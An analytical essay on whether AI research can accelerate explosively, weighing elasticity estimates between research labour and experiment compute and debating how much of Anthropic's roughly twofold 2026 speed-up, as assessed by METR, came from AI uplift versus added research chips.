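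The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab and year. Since this version of the model also controls for training compute, the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcount changed as wages and compute prices changed, so it provides little evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

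If the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute is wrong by a constant factor, the elasticity stays the same, because every value is multiplied by the same number. This holds even for a large error, such as assuming that OpenAI's experiments used a third as much compute as its final runs in 2024, when they probably used about nine times as much. But an error that changes over time would distort the elasticity, and the ratio can change quickly. Based on OpenAI's 2025 spending, its largest final run probably shrank that year while its R&D compute grew.

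The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff outside research, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork. The estimate based on compute also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. One alternative calculation lowers that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, while the near-frontier estimate stays close to zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1 and therefore implies an upper limit on the pace of progress. With Greenblatt's weights, that limit would be almost 800 times the current pace, too high to matter for now.

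### What depends on the size of experiments

The elasticity matters most for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no additional chips. Each improvement in algorithms effectively adds AI researchers, who then find the next one. Progress can accelerate only if the extra labour speeds it up by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

Ho and Whitfill define the returns to research, r, so that doubling research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If labour alone can do the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their estimates of r for several areas of AI fall on both sides of 1. In a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed experiment compute, the returns to labour are r multiplied by labour's exponent, and this product must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. With their exponent of one third, an r of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and all their central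 estimates fall below 1. Acceleration would need an r above 3, or above 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponent.

According to Whitfill and Wu, an elasticity above 1 brings the threshold back to 1, because abundant labour can eventually substitute for almost all compute. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits the pace of progress, and the acceleration stops unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider it implausible that ideas become easier to find, since progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

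Whether progress can become explosive depends largely on whether experiments must be near frontier size. If labs can extrapolate from ever smaller trials, extra researchers can keep finding improvements on the same chips. But evidence that some of the most valuable methods help only at large scale suggests that labs need near-frontier trials, in which case the number of chips limits progress.

### The dispute over economic estimates

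Epoch AI has argued that experience from the rest of the economy makes a software explosion less likely. In a passage that Forethought quotes, it cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing and concludes that, at this value, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that, if the two inputs have equal weights, research could never exceed about six times today's pace. He was told that economists' estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

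Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Economists usually study cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, because companies reorganise work to use the more plentiful input, and AIs doing research could reorganise much faster. Economists also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

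Davidson considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, given how much researchers could gain from better ideas, better experiments and more efficient code. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Researchers interviewed for another Forethought study guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty. The lower half of that range is compatible with much stronger limits than Davidson expects.

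Greenblatt, commenting on Davidson's article, uses historical trends to argue against low elasticities of substitution between compute and research labour. He estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, but neither has happened.

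Davidson found this argument persuasive against the version based on compute, but less so against the version based on near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run hasn't grown by close to a factor of 100 million, and he guesses that it has fallen slightly. Labs would also have to keep increasing their compute spending to run the same number of these experiments, which is consistent with their rising spending.

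*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary lab with the same compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. If that lab would make much less progress, then a lab with many more and much faster researchers should make much more. Otherwise, today's labs would by coincidence have just the amount of labour beyond which more stops helping. Davidson considers a similar thought experiment probably the best argument against the near-frontier version. But he notes that defenders of that version could accept the coincidence, since today's researchers do complain of too little compute, while slower ones would have more than they could use.

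Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would add little. They instead propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Such trials could measure substitution directly at small scale, but checking whether the improvements work in the largest models would take frontier-scale training runs, which few organisations can afford.

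### From faster engineering to faster progress

All these formulas need a figure for labour, and coding speed is a poor substitute. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that at the start of April 2026 AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would have. Many tasks took a third to a tenth as much human time as before. But people had also moved towards tasks that suit AI, some of little value, and the code was often less reliable.

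He estimated that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The speedup shrinks at each step of the estimate because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to research, and research accounts for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress.

A few days later, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the engineering speed-up to 1.75-fold. He estimated a 1.55-fold speed-up for staff work as a whole, which in his formula makes research 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. That overall speed-up is still within his earlier range.

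By the same formula, doubling the pace of overall progress would take about 5.3 times as much labour. Anthropic said in its system card that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of such a high figure. A figure that high would follow from an exponent of about 0.25 for labour, which is at the edge of Ho and Whitfill's range, so the disagreement may partly be about how much experiments limit research.

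In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time and that AI hadn't sped up the rest, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Greenblatt's formula then puts research at 1.8 times its earlier pace. If AI uses almost twice as many lines for the same function, Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, which means research at about 1.4 to 1.5 times the earlier pace. His central guess for the uplift is around 2.5.

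Kwa adds that compute matters even when people focus on AI uplift. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling experiment compute in a year multiplies research input by 1.6, about as much as a 2.5-fold uplift does. Some of that growth only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, as it did before AI tools became useful.

Researchers revised their estimates sharply upwards in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Cotra (2026) worked backwards from that result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with modelling help from Greenblatt. Research would have to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress by itself. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI. If labour and compute have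 equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Because ideas had become harder to find after months of faster progress, she guessed that the current uplift was about tenfold.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of that much acceleration by November below 4%. Under Greenblatt's formula, achieving it with fixed compute would require about 3.7 times as much labour.

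Estimates of labour growth worked back from a research speed-up depend heavily on what happened to experiment compute. Suppose research went 2.5 times as fast, and labour and experiment compute have equal weights. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour must have risen 6.3-fold if compute stayed on its earlier trend, but only 3.1-fold if compute rose to twice that trend. If the elasticity is 0.5 and compute stayed on trend, more labour could at most have doubled the speed, so it could not explain the speed-up alone. With twice the compute, a 3.3-fold rise in labour would have been enough.

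## What Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 shows about experiment compute

Anthropic's progress in 2026 is the best available test of what happens when AI makes researchers more productive, because METR studied it from inside the company. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI. Tadepalli replied that much of the speedup METR attributed to AI came from extra research chips.

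### What METR found

METR sent a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for the eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

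The main measure was Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
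| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models have come close to the top score on many of the index's benchmarks.

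The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Whether there was only one jump matters for the role of AI, because Anthropic attributed that jump to people. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

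METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, though it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But labs had already released the first reasoning models during METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a later doubling.

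AI mostly helped Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine them.

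Anthropic's internal estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

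### What METR said about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it was well placed to judge because Anthropic showed it training compute for both pre-training and reinforcement learning. But final training runs probably take a minority of R&D compute, so experiment compute could have grown much faster than before while training compute stayed on its earlier trend.

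METR also forecast no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article. The summary adds that Tadepalli found no other statement about R&D compute in METR's report. The forecast covers only the coming year, so it doesn't show how much extra experiment compute contributed to the past year's acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind the forecast.

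Anthropic's staff describe compute as a limit. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and another said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Tadepalli reconciles these remarks with METR's forecast by assuming that Anthropic can keep adding research chips as its staff need them.

An outside check might have helped show how Anthropic allocated its compute. METR had planned to examine how the company divided it between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

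### Why part of the credit may belong to chips

Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI doubles the output of a lab's staff while its R&D compute stays the same. The pace rises 1.46-fold, and so does the benefit of one more chip. If chips still cost the same, the lab gains by adding more until its compute has also doubled, at which point the benefit of another chip has fallen back to its price.

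A lab that behaves this way multiplies labour and compute by the same factor, and the exponents then determine how much each contributes. Labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying this to the 80% that METR credited to AI gives

AI uplift: 0.55 × 80% = 44%

extra R&D compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%

The other 20% still comes from other causes. These are shares of a speed-up that multiplies, so they are easiest to see as factors. Cotra estimated that research must go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. At 2.5, Tadepalli's split means

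1.50 (AI) × 1.39 (compute) × 1.20 (other causes) ≈ 2.5

The two accounts imply different amounts of AI uplift. In Tadepalli's, AI made staff about 2.1 times as productive, and R&D compute rose to 2.1 times its earlier trend. If compute stayed on trend and AI accounted for the full 80%, the uplift had to be about 3.8-fold. Kwa's central guess from code output, about 2.5-fold, is between the two, but he made it in July and assumed AI didn't help with tasks other than coding. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12-fold uplift, which would fit METR's account better if one could take them at face value. The 2.1-fold and 3.8-fold calculations don't account for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the uplift needed.

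METR and Tadepalli may be estimating different things. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, because the chips became worth buying only once AI had made researchers more productive. If so, 80% is the share of the acceleration that would disappear without AI, and 44% is the share that AI contributed directly.

The distinction affects Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling counts only if AI automation is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. If AI leads a company to buy more chips and the chips speed up research, it is unclear whether the gain counts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's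 models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Whether Anthropic would have added that much compute

Tadepalli's central assumption is that each additional chip costs as much as the last, but he concedes that this is probably false. To get more chips, Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the cost of another unit of compute rises as R&D uses more, the lab stops adding chips sooner, and more of the credit for the acceleration belongs to AI. The following table shows this effect, calculated with Greenblatt's formula for research that goes 2.5 times as fast, with 20% of the credit assigned to other causes.

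| Rise in the cost of another chip when R&D compute doubles | R&D compute relative to its earlier trend | Credit to AI | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 times | 44% | 36% |
| 1.15-fold | 1.8 times | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6 times | 57% | 23% |
| 2-fold | 1.4 times | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.4 times | 64% | 16% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. This matches the last row, where AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration that AI and compute explain together. But his claim that AI accounts for less than half of the whole acceleration fails if the cost rises by just 15% per doubling.

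Prices suggest a larger increase than that. Anthropic may have paid up to $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour for xAI's chips in 2026, 2.9 times what Epoch AI thinks it paid in 2024. Its capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025 alone, or about two and a half doublings, so the price rose by at most 1.5-fold per doubling. A 1.5-fold rise would give AI 57% of the credit and compute 23%. This comparison is crude because chip prices also depend on other companies' demand, and because taking a chip away from serving customers costs Anthropic the revenue it would have earned.

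Money was probably not what limited Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses that expansion as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

Rising costs matter less if labour and compute are poor substitutes, as the researchers' remarks about being short of compute suggest. The lab then buys many extra chips even at a high price, because its faster researchers need them so much. Tadepalli finds that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with every doubling.

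A second objection is that Anthropic may not have had time to move enough chips to research. Tadepalli replies that he would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't think about compute allocation every month. He calculates that AI could account for 80% of the joint effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. In the example above, that means raising R&D compute to less than about 1.3 times its trend instead of 2.1 times. Such a slow adjustment would be surprising if Anthropic could reassign many of its chips, but less so if it had to wait for new data centres.

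The result also depends on the weights of labour and compute. If labour had a weight of 0.9, AI would get 72% of the credit and compute 8%. Tadepalli considers a weight that high implausible because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a weight below 0.55. At a weight of one third, close to what Ho and Whitfill found from spending, AI would get 27% and compute 53%. However, spending shares may understate the value of making existing staff faster.

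### Whether Anthropic's R&D compute grew fast enough

Public spending figures are a rough way to check whether Anthropic added research chips, as Tadepalli expects. R&D compute was already growing quickly before AI sped up research, so only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration.

Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier. If R&D's share rose from 60% in 2025 to two thirds in 2026, spending on R&D compute grew about 4.8-fold. The result then depends on which earlier period serves as the trend:

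| Earlier trend in spending | R&D compute relative to trend | Effect on the pace of research | Share of a 2.5-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2024 and 2025, about fourfold a year | 1.2 times | 1.08 times | 9% |
| 2025 only, 2.7-fold | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 28% |

Both shares are below Tadepalli's 36%. If 20% of the credit went to other causes, AI would get between 52% and 71%, which is less than METR's figure.

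These numbers could easily be wrong. Two thirds is probably a high estimate of R&D's share, and if the share fell in 2026, R&D compute may not have exceeded its trend. But many of the chips Anthropic added in 2025 may have arrived late in the year, in which case researchers had much more compute in 2026 than the growth in spending suggests.

Anthropic could also have bought more research chips for reasons unrelated to AI uplift. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, which gives it more money for compute. Even the kind of accounting that Tadepalli suspects METR used would count chips bought because of revenue growth as compute.

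Tadepalli argues that compute's role in the acceleration supports limits on R&D compute, but this argument depends less than it seems to on how much of the acceleration came from compute. In Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute slows research by about 27%, whatever caused the earlier acceleration. A regulator would need to know how much research would slow if a lab lost chips now, and past growth in compute doesn't show that.

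### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind also uses AI for most of its coding, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

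According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. If AI-written code were enough to speed up research, the speedup should have been visible over those months. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

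The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more staff accomplish. Kwa notes that Anthropic's contributors each produced 2.5 times as much code as before in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and eight times as much by the second quarter of 2026. By his method, these increases imply AI uplifts of 1.6 and 2.8, respectively. An uplift of 1.6 would make research about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Google could have missed a change that small, since even METR's main estimate for Anthropic has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

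In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Kavukcuoglu's remark need not contradict the October report. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without speeding up progress. His statement may also reflect newer models than the October figures do, and a lab can release models more often by changing its schedule.

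Google's experience fits Tadepalli's view if its researchers got better coding tools without proportionally more chips, but it fits METR's view equally well if Google's tools helped its researchers less than Claude helped Anthropic's researchers. Google hasn't published how its experiment compute changed, and it hasn't said whether the extra compute behind Gemini 4 Argon went to experiments or to the final training run.

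### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a monthly record of Anthropic's R&D compute since early 2024, divided into experiments, final runs and internal inference. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, extra chips can't have caused the acceleration. If it rose to about twice that trend, Tadepalli's split is roughly right. Anthropic's published snapshot gives only percentages for one week, but measuring growth requires amounts over time.

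Internal inference needs a separate line because it belongs partly to both explanations, since coding agents use R&D compute to produce research labour.

Timing could also help separate the effect of chips from that of AI, because Anthropic gets new chips and new internal models on different dates. If its researchers find improvements faster soon after a large cluster opens, chips are the more likely cause, and if the pace changes when they start using a stronger model, AI is the more likely cause. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be better for this comparison than the capability index, since a discovery affects the index only after the lab has trained a model with it.

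The randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill propose would be more direct, especially if they varied AI tools as well as chips. A lab could give some teams stronger AI tools, some more chips, some both and some neither, then compare how many useful improvements each team finds. Suppose the tools double a team's labour and the lab doubles the team's chips. In Greenblatt's formula, the tools alone make research 1.46 times as fast, the chips alone 1.37 times and both together twice as fast, because the separate effects multiply.

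If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the tools and chips together have a larger effect than the product of their separate effects. At an elasticity of 0.5, the tools alone give 1.38 and the chips alone 1.29, which multiply to 1.78, but both together still give 2. AI's share of the credit is then 46% if one counts the tools first and 63% if the chips come first, so even perfect data would not produce a single correct split.
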